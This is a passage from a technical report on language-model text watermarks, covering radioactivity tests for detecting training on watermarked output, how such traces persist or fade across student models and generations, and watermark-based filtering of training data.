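The definition depends on a statistical test, not on the quality of the student. The test's null hypothesis describes how a model's scores are distributed by chance, and it must be true of every model that did not train on the dataset. The dataset is α-radioactive for that test if the test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value below α. The p-value is the probability that a model without such training would score at least as high. For a 10⁻⁶-radioactive dataset, that probability is less than one in a million.

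A tester who has the student's weights can proceed in four steps:

1. Feed the student text that the teacher wrote with the watermark on. The student need not have trained on this text, though the test is much more powerful if it did.
2. At each position, record the token to which the student gives the highest probability.
3. Remove repeats. Count each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once, and skip positions whose preceding tokens already appeared earlier in the same text, because the student could simply copy what followed them.
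4. Use the key to find out how many of the remaining predictions are on the green list, and compare their share with chance.

The third step is essential. Without it, models that had never trained on marked text produced an average p-value of 0.053 instead of about 0.5. In a variant of the test that uses only the student's replies, the average fell below 10⁻³⁰, so the test would almost certainly have flagged an innocent developer's model. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out that a key can also cause errors if it happens to favour phrases that are common in ordinary language. So they tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values came closest to the expected distribution.

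The test is sensitive because it scores many predictions. In the 2024 experiments, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, and the weights-based test scored 225,000 predictions. By chance, 56,250 of these would be expected to be green, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires only about 57,130 green predictions, or 25.4% instead of 25%, so a change in roughly one prediction out of 250 is enough to provide strong evidence.

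Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. When 5% of the examples were watermarked, a test for traces of the watermark in the fine-tuned model gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even on text that model had never seen. When the test used the model's training text, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with only 1% of the examples watermarked.

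### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

Whether a student learns the watermark depends most on how many preceding tokens determine the seed. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion possible two-token contexts and about 10¹⁸ four-token contexts. A student rarely sees the same long context often enough to learn which tokens the key favours after it. The table gives typical p-values from another of the 2024 experiments, in which students trained only on marked continuations of Wikipedia articles and the researchers scored 30,000 tokens of the students' output.

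| Preceding tokens in the seed | Green list | Gumbel scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The training texts were about equally easy to detect in every row, so the decline comes from the students' learning, not from a weaker watermark. Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text used four tokens, the length that left the faintest trace here.

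The share of marked data limits how large each learned bias can be. If the phrase "To save memory you" appears in both marked and unmarked text, and 1% of its occurrences are marked, then "can" follows it about 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. If 5% are marked, "can" follows it 51.25% of the time. Even a student model that matched its data perfectly would therefore learn very little bias from a lightly marked web crawl, although a large enough test might still detect it.

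The amount of marked data a tester needs also depends on the tester's access to the student. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 1,900 mathematical solutions, varying the share that was marked with a three-token context, and examined only the text the students then wrote. Their detector did no better than chance when 10% or less of the solutions were marked, but it identified more than 90% of the students when 75% were marked.

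The trace is also stronger when the model fits its training data more closely. In the 2024 study, training for four passes through the data instead of one lowered the p-value from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻³⁵, and raising the learning rate tenfold lowered it from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole model left a weaker trace, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹.

The trace is also weaker outside the contexts in which the student learned it. A student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages. Contexts from the English training data seldom recur in another language, so few of the student's learned preferences apply there.

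### Students that write marked text themselves

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student model's ordinary output can set off the teacher's watermark detector, a much stronger effect than a faint statistical trace. They had Llama 2 7B write 640,000 watermarked passages and fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on them. The student then wrote 200-token passages with an ordinary sampler, and they ran the usual watermark detector on each one.

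In the table, δ is the amount added to the logits of green tokens. Perplexity is measured with a larger model, and repetition is the share of three-token sequences that had already appeared in the same passage.

| Teacher's watermark | Student's median p-value | Student's perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained copy) | 0.5 | 11.8 | 3% |
| Green list, same list everywhere, δ = 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 20.3 | 5% |
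| Green list, 1-token context, δ = 1 | 0.02 | 14.9 | 3% |
| Green list, 1-token context, δ = 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 19.2 | 4% |
| Green list, 2-token context, δ = 2 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 3% |
| Gumbel, 2-token context | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.7 | 34% |
| Gumbel, 4-token context | 0.3 | 11.9 | 11% |

The student learned the mark best when the green list was the same everywhere, because every context then favored the same tokens. A stronger boost to those tokens also helped, while making the green list depend on a longer context made learning much harder. Gu and colleagues describe the weaker marks as slow to learn rather than unlearnable, since more training kept lowering the p-values. In one case, five times as much training reduced the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

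The student in the row for the green list with a two-token context barely learned the mark, yet its perplexity rose almost as much as that of the student with the fixed list. This fits the account of averaging, because the student could not memorise which words were green in each of a billion contexts but learned to choose unlikely words more often. Perplexity did not change under the Gumbel scheme with a four-token context, which is non-distortionary for each token.

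The Gumbel rows show another kind of damage, repetition. With a two-token context, the teacher's text often fell into loops, and the student learned to loop as well, with both reaching 34% repetition. The student's low perplexity of 7.7 is misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict. SynthID-Text's rule for repeated contexts removes the cause of these loops.

A developer who has the teacher's full probabilities can pass on a watermark more efficiently than by training on sampled words. *MarkTune* (2025), which builds the watermark into a model's weights, reports training a Llama 2 7B student this way on a teacher of the same design. The detector caught 98.2% of the teacher's texts and 91.6% of the student's, with little change in perplexity. The experiment did not include smaller students. An AI company can easily use this method with its own models, but a customer who sees only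 text cannot.

A student that learns the mark well can also cause false attributions. Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on marked answers from a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The student answered 71% of those requests. Its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the chat model's key, so a detector would often have attributed them to the chat model.

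Further training on ordinary text removed the students' ability to write marked passages but left detectable traces. In the 2024 study by Sander and colleagues, fine-tuning a student again on human writing raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence that it had trained on marked text. After Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their students further on unmarked reasoning, tests on the students' writing caught almost none of them, but a test with access to the weights still identified 95% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

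### Whether the student is worse

Perplexity and repetition measure how a student writes, but a laboratory cares more about whether the student's answers are right. The TextSeal study by Sander and colleagues, published in May 2026, compared students trained on watermarked and unmarked reasoning. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the student was the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student had failed to solve. The teacher wrote out its reasoning and answers under each of three watermarks and once without any. Each watermark used a three-token context.

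A filter then discarded unfinished solutions, wrong answers and repetitive text. Each student trained on the remaining solutions and took GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The untrained student had scored 64.5%. To check whether differences in the amount of data explained the results, the researchers repeated the training with equal numbers of solutions and then with equal amounts of text.

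| Watermark on the training text | All usable solutions | 1,991 solutions each | Equal amounts of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Gumbel | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |

In the first column, the students trained on marked text scored 10.7 to 15.4 percentage points higher than the untrained model, and the student trained on unmarked text scored 11.0 points higher. The study also reports these gains as "10-15%", but they are percentage points. Relative to the untrained model's score, the gains from marked text were 17% to 24%.

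TextSeal's 4.4-point lead over unmarked text is no reason to think that watermarking helps. The unmarked student improved by 3.3 points when it trained on fewer solutions, which suggests that the choice of solutions and the randomness of training matter as much as the watermark. The Gumbel student used the same 1,991 solutions in all three columns, and its score still varied by 1.1 points. Sander and colleagues found no significant change from watermarking. Their experiment rules out a large loss of accuracy in this setting, but not a loss of one or two points.

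All three watermarks left a detectable trace, with p-values of about 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel and 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal. The researchers used favourable conditions, feeding each student its own training text and scoring between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions. The trace was small despite the low p-values. Over that many predictions, an average Gumbel score of only 1.007 to 1.009 per token, compared with the 1 expected by chance, is enough to produce a p-value of 10⁻²⁵.

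Under the Gumbel scheme, the teacher got stuck in loops more often, so only 39.8% of its solutions were usable after filtering, compared with 48.0% without a watermark. The same amount of teacher computation therefore produced about a sixth fewer training examples. SynthID-Text caused no such loss, with 48.2% of solutions usable.

Chang and colleagues trained 100 students for each of three context lengths, with a different TextSeal key for every student, so their result is less likely to depend on the choice of a single key. On GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, students trained on marked text matched, on average, a control trained on unmarked text. The study had only one control, so the comparison is weak evidence about small differences.

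They also compared the weights of one marked student with those of its unmarked counterpart. They subtracted the change both students shared, which they took to be the task, and treated the remainder as the effect of the watermark. Moving the marked student's weights a small step back along this remainder made the watermark's trace disappear, while a much larger step along the task direction left it detectable. This suggests that a student can learn the watermark and the mathematics fairly separately. But the remainder may contain more than the watermark's effect, because the two students had also trained on different solutions.

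The older experiment with 100,000 instructions, which used a strong green-list watermark (δ = 3), is less reassuring about strong marks. The average score on four benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and programming was 15.7% after training on fully marked data and 15.8% after training on unmarked data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the student trained on fully marked data scored 31.0% and the one trained on unmarked data scored 33.6%. However, the student whose data was half marked scored highest, at 35.0%, and each mixture had only one student, so the drop may come from variation between training runs.

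Some marks harm student models through design flaws that have little to do with word statistics. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) wanted marks that would reliably survive training. An ordinary green list faded from a z-score of about 20 in the generated data to about 6 in the student's output, still above their threshold of 4. For classifiers, they considered planting a trigger, a word that always appears with one label. A rare word is easy to spot, but they note that a common word damages the classifier. If "film" always accompanied a negative label, the student would become more likely to label harmless reviews containing it as negative. They used poetic style as a less obvious trigger, and many of their classifiers still scored above 90%. For marks in generated answers, they report no significant loss of usefulness.

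None of these studies appears to have measured how much a student's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same problem. A student that learns to write "can" 75% of the time varies slightly less at that point than one that chooses evenly between two words, with an entropy of 0.81 bits instead of 1. The GSM8K tests in the TextSeal study could not show such a loss, because they used only the student's most likely token at each step and collected one answer per problem.

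### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Distillation raises the probability of every token in the teacher's solution. Many reinforcement learning methods instead compare each attempt with the average of its group, then raise the probability of tokens in better attempts and lower it for tokens in worse ones. This should make a watermark harder to learn. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts at the memory problem pass, and the key leads six of the passing attempts and six of the failing ones to write "can". The update raises the probability of that word six times and lowers it six times, so the effects cancel.

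The cancellation fails if the developer keeps only the eight successful attempts and trains on them as ordinary examples. Six of the eight examples then contain "can", as they would in distillation. No published experiment appears to have tested either case with a watermark on the model's own attempts. Chang and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning on unmarked attempts, starting from an already marked student, and the trace survived.

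A judge's scores can carry a bias even when the training text does not. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student model wrote every answer itself and received only a score from a judge. The judge secretly added 5% of the scoring scale to good answers that used one of two registered alternatives, such as two styles of quotation mark, and subtracted 5% from those that used the other. After training, the share of correct answers that used the favoured alternative was 6 to 65 percentage points higher than with an unbiased judge. Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points. The method also worked when the alternatives were strategies, such as writing a program that solves a large problem from the top down or one that builds up from small cases.

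This is a deliberate mark on the feedback, not a text watermark. A watermark on the judge's written comments could not reach the student by this path, since the student never sees them. But the result shows how strongly reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference that it consistently rewards. The cancellation in the earlier example requires a reward that doesn't depend on the watermark.

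The students trained on watermarked text in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, although one teacher had 120 billion. In the 2024 study, a student with 13 billion parameters showed almost the same trace as one with 7 billion, so size alone may matter little. A frontier laboratory can update all of a model's weights over far more data, which gives the student more chances to learn the watermark's bias. But a more capable teacher often puts more of its probability on one next word, which leaves a weaker watermark to learn. Nobody appears to have published a test of a frontier model trained on watermarked text, or of pretraining on a web crawl in which a small share of the pages are watermarked.

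## What happens when watermarked text is reused over several generations

Watermarks can build up from one model to the next, but only if every generation adds the same preferences again and most of its training text carries them. In practice, this requires a provider to keep one key and train largely on its own marked output. If the provider changes the key, later generations no longer reinforce the same preferences, and human text in the training data limits how strong those preferences can become. No published experiment appears to have retrained language models for several generations on text with a deployed watermark, so the evidence is indirect.

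### "Grey" and "overcast" over three generations

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast" after "today was cold and", and its provider uses a one-round tournament with two candidates. If the key favours "grey", 75% of the marked text has "grey" at this point. Now assume that a successor trains only on this text and learns the probabilities in every context perfectly. It gives "grey" a probability of 0.75 before its own watermark acts. The provider then marks the successor's output with the same key, which favours "grey" in the same place again. Each generation changes the probability p to

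1 − (1 − p)²,

so it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.996. After three generations "overcast" has almost vanished from this context, although it was never the worse word.

A simple word count would miss the loss, because the same key favours "overcast" in about as many other contexts.

With a fresh key in each generation, the second key may favour either word. Starting from 0.75, it raises the probability of "grey" to 0.94 a quarter of the time, lowers it to 0.56 a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average stays at 0.75, but the probability in any single context drifts, and once it is close to 0 or 1 it moves very little. Variety can be measured by the chance that two responses use different words at this point. That chance starts at 50%, and after three generations it averages about 25% if every generation uses the same key and 35% if each uses a fresh one.

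Ordinary random sampling doesn't consistently favor either spelling. With 10,000 unmarked examples, the share of "grey" would typically be half a percentage point above or below 50%. Errors of this kind produce the slow drift behind ordinary model collapse. If only the first model marks its text, the preference for "grey" doesn't grow either, because a perfect student would learn a probability of 0.75 and generate text with that same probability.

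A student that learned a strong watermark's preferences perfectly would lose most of its variety in the first generation. Each round of a thirty-round tournament shifts the probabilities as a fresh one-round key would, so one generation removes as much variety as thirty generations with fresh one-round keys. A single thirty-round key lowers the average chance that two responses differ at this point from 50% to 11% or less, and the Gumbel scheme with one key lowers it to zero. Fortunately, real students learn preferences tied to four preceding tokens poorly.

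### Replayed sampling noise

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated watermark keys. It tested replayed random numbers, not a deployed watermark, but the mechanism is closely related.

The experiment used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. This is the Gumbel scheme's rule in another form. A watermark computes the random numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, whereas vLLM computes them from a seed and the position in the response. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every response gets the same random numbers at a given position. Using that seed again in the next generation repeats them.

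Liu and Han trained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output over several generations. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. Liu and Han then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these to produce the next generation. Their main measure, u4, is the number of distinct four-word sequences in 800 continuations divided by the total number of such sequences. A value of 1 means no sequence occurs twice. They also measured perplexity with an older model, GPT-2-large.

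| Model | Seeds | u4, start | u4, third generation | Perplexity, start | Perplexity, third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Replayed | 0.930 | 0.280 | 91 | 1,837 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Independent | 0.933 | 0.992 | 85 | 300 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Replayed | 0.986 | 0.377 | 79 | 940 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Independent | 0.999 | 0.999 | 79 | 117 |
| StableLM-3B | Replayed | 0.983 | 0.045 | 115 | 5,956 |
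| StableLM-3B | Independent | 0.999 | 1.000 | 114 | 196 |

Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety with replayed seeds and kept it with independent ones. The eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, saw its variety fall only to 0.969 with replayed seeds. In one run of StableLM-2-1.6B, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 continuations at the start and in all 800 after three generations.

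Even with independent seeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity more than tripled, and its text turned into word lists and switches between languages. The u4 score does not detect this failure, because incoherent texts can all differ from one another.

To find out what caused the fast loss, Liu and Han varied two things separately: whether all responses shared a seed, and whether the next generation reused the same seeds. The table gives u4 for StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations.

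| | Same seeds every generation | New seeds every generation |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all responses | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each response | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The collapse needed both sharing and replay. Liu and Han explain this with a simple growth equation. Suppose a token has probability p at some position in every response, and its random number there is x, where a small x helps it to win. It then appears in a share w of the responses, with

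w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

If training closes a fraction η of the gap between p and w, the next model's probability is

p + η(w − p).

A token with p = 0.05 whose x is about 0.051, among the lowest 5% of draws, appears in 38% of the responses instead of 5%. If η is 0.5, its probability rises to 21% in the next model, then to 52% and 74% in the following two if they reuse the same x. If every response has its own x, the average of w is exactly p, so the token's probability doesn't rise or fall on average.

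The equation predicts which seed rules are dangerous but not which models are vulnerable. Among thirteen models that trained on a shared pool of text, those whose first responses had the most openings in common later kept the most variety, which is the opposite of what the equation implies.

Some of the damage persisted after Liu and Han removed its cause. When they gave the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B a separate seed for each response, u4 recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every continuation still appeared in 46% of them. Similarly, if a provider changed its key after several generations, the model might keep some of the biases it learned from the old key.

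The effect of replay also depended on the sampling temperature. The main experiment used a temperature of 1. At 0.7, replay made almost no difference to the two StableLM models over six generations. Liu and Han suggest this was because too few tokens had a moderate probability in many different texts at once.

### How closely replayed noise resembles a watermark

Liu and Han call a shared seed an "unkeyed watermark". The comparison fits a Gumbel scheme with one fixed key better than it fits tournament sampling, because tournament sampling keeps some real randomness.

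The larger difference between a replayed seed and a watermark is how often each repeats the same bias. A replayed seed favours the same tokens at the same position in every response, whatever the text is about. At one position, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" in 262 of 800 continuations, when about 5 would have been normal. A watermark's preferences depend on the preceding tokens, so a student model's training data contains far fewer examples of each one, except perhaps at the start of an answer.

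The experiment also favoured collapse by using no human text after the first step, and most of its results rest on a single run per model. Repeated preferences can clearly compound within a few generations, but the speed of the collapse is a poor predictor of the effect of Claude's or Gemini's watermark.

Replayed seeds may also have affected earlier research on model collapse. Liu and Han examined a published experiment by Kazdan and colleagues that fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-27B on its own output. The experiment's software sent 64 identical prompts with one seeded configuration. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim that this explains the experiment's conclusions.

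### Marks that nobody renews

A pattern that enters a chain of models only once tends to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and repeated the step for ten generations. The first model named an owl in every test answer. The share fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten.

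Vo and colleagues studied a preference for owls, and they chose two of their three chains because the first model produced plenty of usable data, so a watermark may decay at a very different rate. The decay itself still fits the arithmetic, because nothing renewed the preference after the first model. Vo and colleagues also describe similar work by Roe and colleagues on seven traits, which usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse.

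A trait can leave traces inside a model even after it disappears from the output. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations had still shifted toward those of the owl-loving models. A provider that stopped finding its watermark in a successor's text therefore could not conclude that every trace had gone.

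Training on other text makes the watermark fade faster. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after models with a trained-in green-list watermark were trained for another 1,000 steps on ordinary web pages, a detector caught only 17% to 19% of their texts.

The most direct evidence of what happens over several generations comes from image models. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, tracked image watermarks through repeated cycles of generation and training. The researchers combined weak signals from many images in one statistical test. One method remained highly detectable in later generations even when marked images made up 1% of the training data. Other watermarks degraded severely and eventually disappeared.

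The result shows that a mark can remain detectable after dilution to 1%, but not that it grows stronger, because a test that pools thousands of images can detect a trace that is getting weaker. Image watermarks also change pixels rather than word choices, so the surviving method offers little guidance on text. Persistence depends on a watermark's design. *RaMark* (2026), for example, presents a watermark for tables of generated data that is designed specifically to survive retraining.

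### How much of the text comes from one provider

Mixing watermarked text with other text limits how far the watermark's bias can grow, as well as slowing its growth. Suppose that, where a writer could choose "grey" or "overcast", only part of the training text carries the provider's watermark, and the rest uses the two words equally often in every generation. The same key favours "grey" each time, and each model learns the mixture perfectly. The table shows the model's probability of choosing "grey" before its own watermark is applied.

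| Marked share of the text | After one generation | After three generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

When watermarked text makes up 1% of the training data, a plausible share for a web crawl today, nearly all of the effect appears in the first generation, and later generations add little. Runaway growth is a concern mainly for route 2, where a company can build a whole training set from its own model's output.

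Liu and Han found that the effect similarly depended on the share of responses with the replayed seed. With a tenth of the responses affected, StableLM-2-1.6B still had a u4 of 0.998 after three generations, and with three tenths it had 0.977. StableLM-3B was less resistant. With three tenths affected, its overall u4 fell to 0.625 after five generations, and even among responses with independent seeds it fell to 0.826. Those responses came from the same deteriorating model, so they could not stabilize it as human text would.

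Text from other providers dilutes the mark too, because their keys favour different words in different places. A new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, can have a similar effect within one company. The watermark computes its seeds from tokens, so a successor model that divides text differently may favour different words even under the old key.

Students also learn less than the table assumes. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) tested for traces of watermarked data after pretraining. The signal was indistinguishable from chance at the lowest level of exposure to the marked data and became detectable only at higher levels.

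Verifiers remove a watermark's preference only when it affects the result. If a watermark key favours the wrong first step of a proof, the failed attempts never reach the training set. A preference between "grey" and "overcast" gets through because it doesn't change whether the answer is correct. Chang and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers and little repetition, and their student models still learned the watermark.

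Style filters can also miss shared phrases. Liu and Han's filter judged each continuation separately, so a phrase that appeared once in every continuation passed. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, had more success against ordinary model collapse by keeping texts with less predictable wording. The method estimates predictability from the lengths of repeated passages. Over six generations of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the number of distinct three-word sequences by 42%. It is unknown whether the method would work against a watermark.

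### Changing the key

As a remedy, Liu and Han propose a separate seed for every response. The equivalent for a watermark would be a separate key for every response, which would make detection impractical.

Changing the key with each new model has a much smaller drawback. A detector that tries twenty keys, each with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, would wrongly flag about 6 in 10,000 unmarked texts, according to a formula from Wu and colleagues. A slightly higher detection threshold would offset that increase.

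A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked how often Anthropic would rotate its watermarking keys, and pointed out that dated keys would also reveal roughly when a text was written. Aaronson called a timestamp an interesting idea and said the watermark could at least identify the model.

Using a new seed for each generation slows the build-up but does not rule it out. When Liu and Han gave each generation a new shared seed, "British Army Chief General" was absent from StableLM-3B's text for the first three generations but appeared in 14.5% of continuations by the eighth. In Minitron-4B, the share of the most common phrase rose from 7% to 30% in one generation. A new seed can by chance favour a phrase that an earlier seed made more likely.

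A provider could also use several keys, choosing one at random for each response. Suppose it has four, and one favours "grey" in a given context while the other three favour neither word. If each generation learns perfectly, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.5 to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.68 over three generations, much more slowly than with one key. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) found that attackers who learned to imitate a green-list watermark succeeded less often as the number of keys rose from one to four, which is indirect evidence that mixed keys are harder to learn.

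A provider can also keep one key but use each of its preferences only once. *BiMark* (2025) describes a method by Hu and colleagues that marks a token only when its context is new and samples normally otherwise. If the provider records used contexts across all responses, the key cannot bias thousands of responses in the same way. But a busy service would soon use up the common contexts, so later texts would carry a weaker mark.

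An AI company that trains on its own model's output can turn the watermark off for that text and keep it on for text it generates for the public.

### Whether detection can stop errors from building up

A watermark might also help against ordinary model collapse, since a developer who recognises generated text can leave it out of the training data. In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) worked out how good the detector has to be. A minimax bound concerns the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case.

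The "model" is only a list of probabilities for a fixed set of items. In each generation it receives new samples, some from the real world and the rest from its own previous estimate. An imperfect detector labels them. The theorem covers the case where the real share shrinks towards zero as generated samples multiply. Watermarking then cannot substantially reduce the error unless the detector's miss rate (the share of generated samples it fails to recognise) also shrinks towards zero. If the miss rate falls at least as fast as the real share, the watermark is nearly as useful as perfect labels.

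Suppose a batch has a million samples, of which 10,000 are real. Kanabar and Gastpar measure the value of a batch by its effective sample size, roughly the number of purely real samples that would be equally informative. With perfect labels, that is 10,000. Without labels it is only

10,000² / 1,000,000 = 100.

Adding a detector that never rejects a real sample but misses 20% of the generated ones leaves 10,000 real samples among 208,000, for an effective size of about 480. If the detector missed only 1%, the effective size would be about 5,000.

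If the batch has only 1,000 real samples, its effective size is 1 without labels and about 5 with the detector that misses 20%. The detector still increases the effective size about fivefold, but perfect labels would now increase it a thousandfold. The detector also misses generated text that never had a watermark, so better detection of one provider's watermark cannot solve the problem alone.

Kanabar and Gastpar assume that the watermark does not noticeably change the samples, which is reasonable for faint noise in an image. The assumption fails for text marked under one reused key, because the samples the detector misses contain the key's bias toward certain tokens as well as the earlier model's errors.

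## Using watermarks to filter training data

Kanabar and Gastpar's theorem suggests that a watermark can protect later models only if detectors find nearly all the generated text. Developers would gain most from such detection on route 1, where they don't know who wrote the pages they collect. A commenter on *Watermarking considered overrated*, an Alignment Forum post, calls filtering a real and often overlooked benefit of watermarking. The commenter worries that a model that learns to predict other AIs' text could become dangerous if it started predicting a deceptive superintelligence, which is a separate concern from model collapse.

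Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, propose filtering to prevent collapse in image models. A company would mark its model's images, then detect and remove them when collecting data for the next model. They accept a false-positive rate of about 1%, because losing a few natural images matters little in a very large dataset. They also want the mark to be radioactive, so that other people's models trained on the company's images reproduce it and the filter can catch their images too.

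### From crawl to training set

To filter text by watermark, a developer first collects pages and strips out menus and other boilerplate. A detector then scores each document, which takes little compute because the simplest detectors don't run a language model.

Next, the developer sets a threshold. A low threshold catches more marked documents but also flags more human-written ones. The developer can drop the flagged documents, show them to the model less often, or train on them with a label marking them as probably generated.

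Nemecek and colleagues tested detection on the prose and code from their SynthID-Text experiment, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. At 200 tokens, the detector found 39% of the marked prose from each model, Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama.

Watermark detection on code was close to guessing. A marked program scored higher than an unmarked one in only 55% to 57% of random pairs, compared with 78% to 82% for prose. The programs had few places where the watermark key could affect the choice of token, and they were also short. Fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens.

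### One million documents

Suppose a developer has one million documents of 400 tokens each. The developer's own watermark is in 200,000 of them, and people wrote the other 800,000. If the detector finds 58% of marked documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the filter removes 116,000 marked documents and 8,000 human-written ones. That leaves 876,000 documents, 84,000 of them marked, so the marked share falls from 20% to about 9.6%.

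Suppose that 200,000 of the supposedly human documents came from models that don't use this key. The detector flags only 1% of them, the same rate as for human writing. Filtering then lowers the generated share of the whole collection only from 40% to 32%.

The real web probably contains far more unmarked than marked AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, and on 33% of English-only pages. The third row of the table combines the 24% figure with the 1% marked share from the earlier rough calculation for a web crawl.

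| Collection | Marked | Generated, no readable mark | Human | Generated share before | Generated share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated text marked | 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 20% | 9.6% |
| Half of it marked | 200,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 40% | 32.2% |
| Closer to today's web | 10,000 | 230,000 | 760,000 | 24% | 23.6% |

In the last case, the filter removes 7,600 human documents and only 5,800 marked ones. A stricter threshold would spare most of the human documents but miss even more of the marked ones.

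These detection rates come from two small open models and a detector that simply averages the scores. A deployed system may do better. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at the same target false-positive rate. With 80% detection, the marked share in the first row would fall to 4.8%, but the other two rows would change much less because most of their remaining generated text has no readable mark.

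The filter should remove more of the watermark's bias from a successor's training data than these shares suggest, because the documents it misses tend to be those in which the key changed the fewest token choices. Those documents may still contain as many of the earlier model's mistakes as the ones it catches.

Even a weak detector can measure how much marked text a collection contains. If it flags a share f of the documents, the marked share is

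(f − 0.01) / (0.58 − 0.01).

In the first row, f is 12.4%, which gives the correct answer of 20%. The developer would need to know both error rates for that kind of text. Visokay and colleagues face the same problem with detectors that don't use watermarks. They estimate the false positive rate from pages older than ChatGPT, and the rate of missed texts from benchmark texts whose origin is known.

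### Other keys, rewritten text and edited human writing

Anthropic says its key cannot show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI also uses a watermark. A developer that wants to filter AI text out of a web crawl would therefore need a detector from every provider. Anthropic does not list rival developers doing this kind of filtering among the groups that can use its detector. A developer that sent its crawl to a competitor's detector would also reveal what it was training on.

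Nemecek and colleagues call for a common interface that would return a score from each provider's detector, with stated error rates. They also point to watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can embed. With either approach, false positives would add up, as they do when one detector tries several keys. Ten providers' detectors, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, would together flag nearly 10% of human documents.

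Paraphrasing removes the mark but can leave the earlier model's errors in place. If a model recommends a faulty fix for the memory problem and another model rewords the answer, the filter lets the faulty fix through.

The filter can also make the opposite error and discard human knowledge. Suppose an engineer finds a new fix without AI, describes it in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate the post into English. The translation carries the watermark, so the filter may drop it. If the engineer instead writes in English and asks Claude to correct only the grammar, the few corrections may not be detectable, according to Anthropic. Its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Nobody knows how often such edited text is flagged in practice, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

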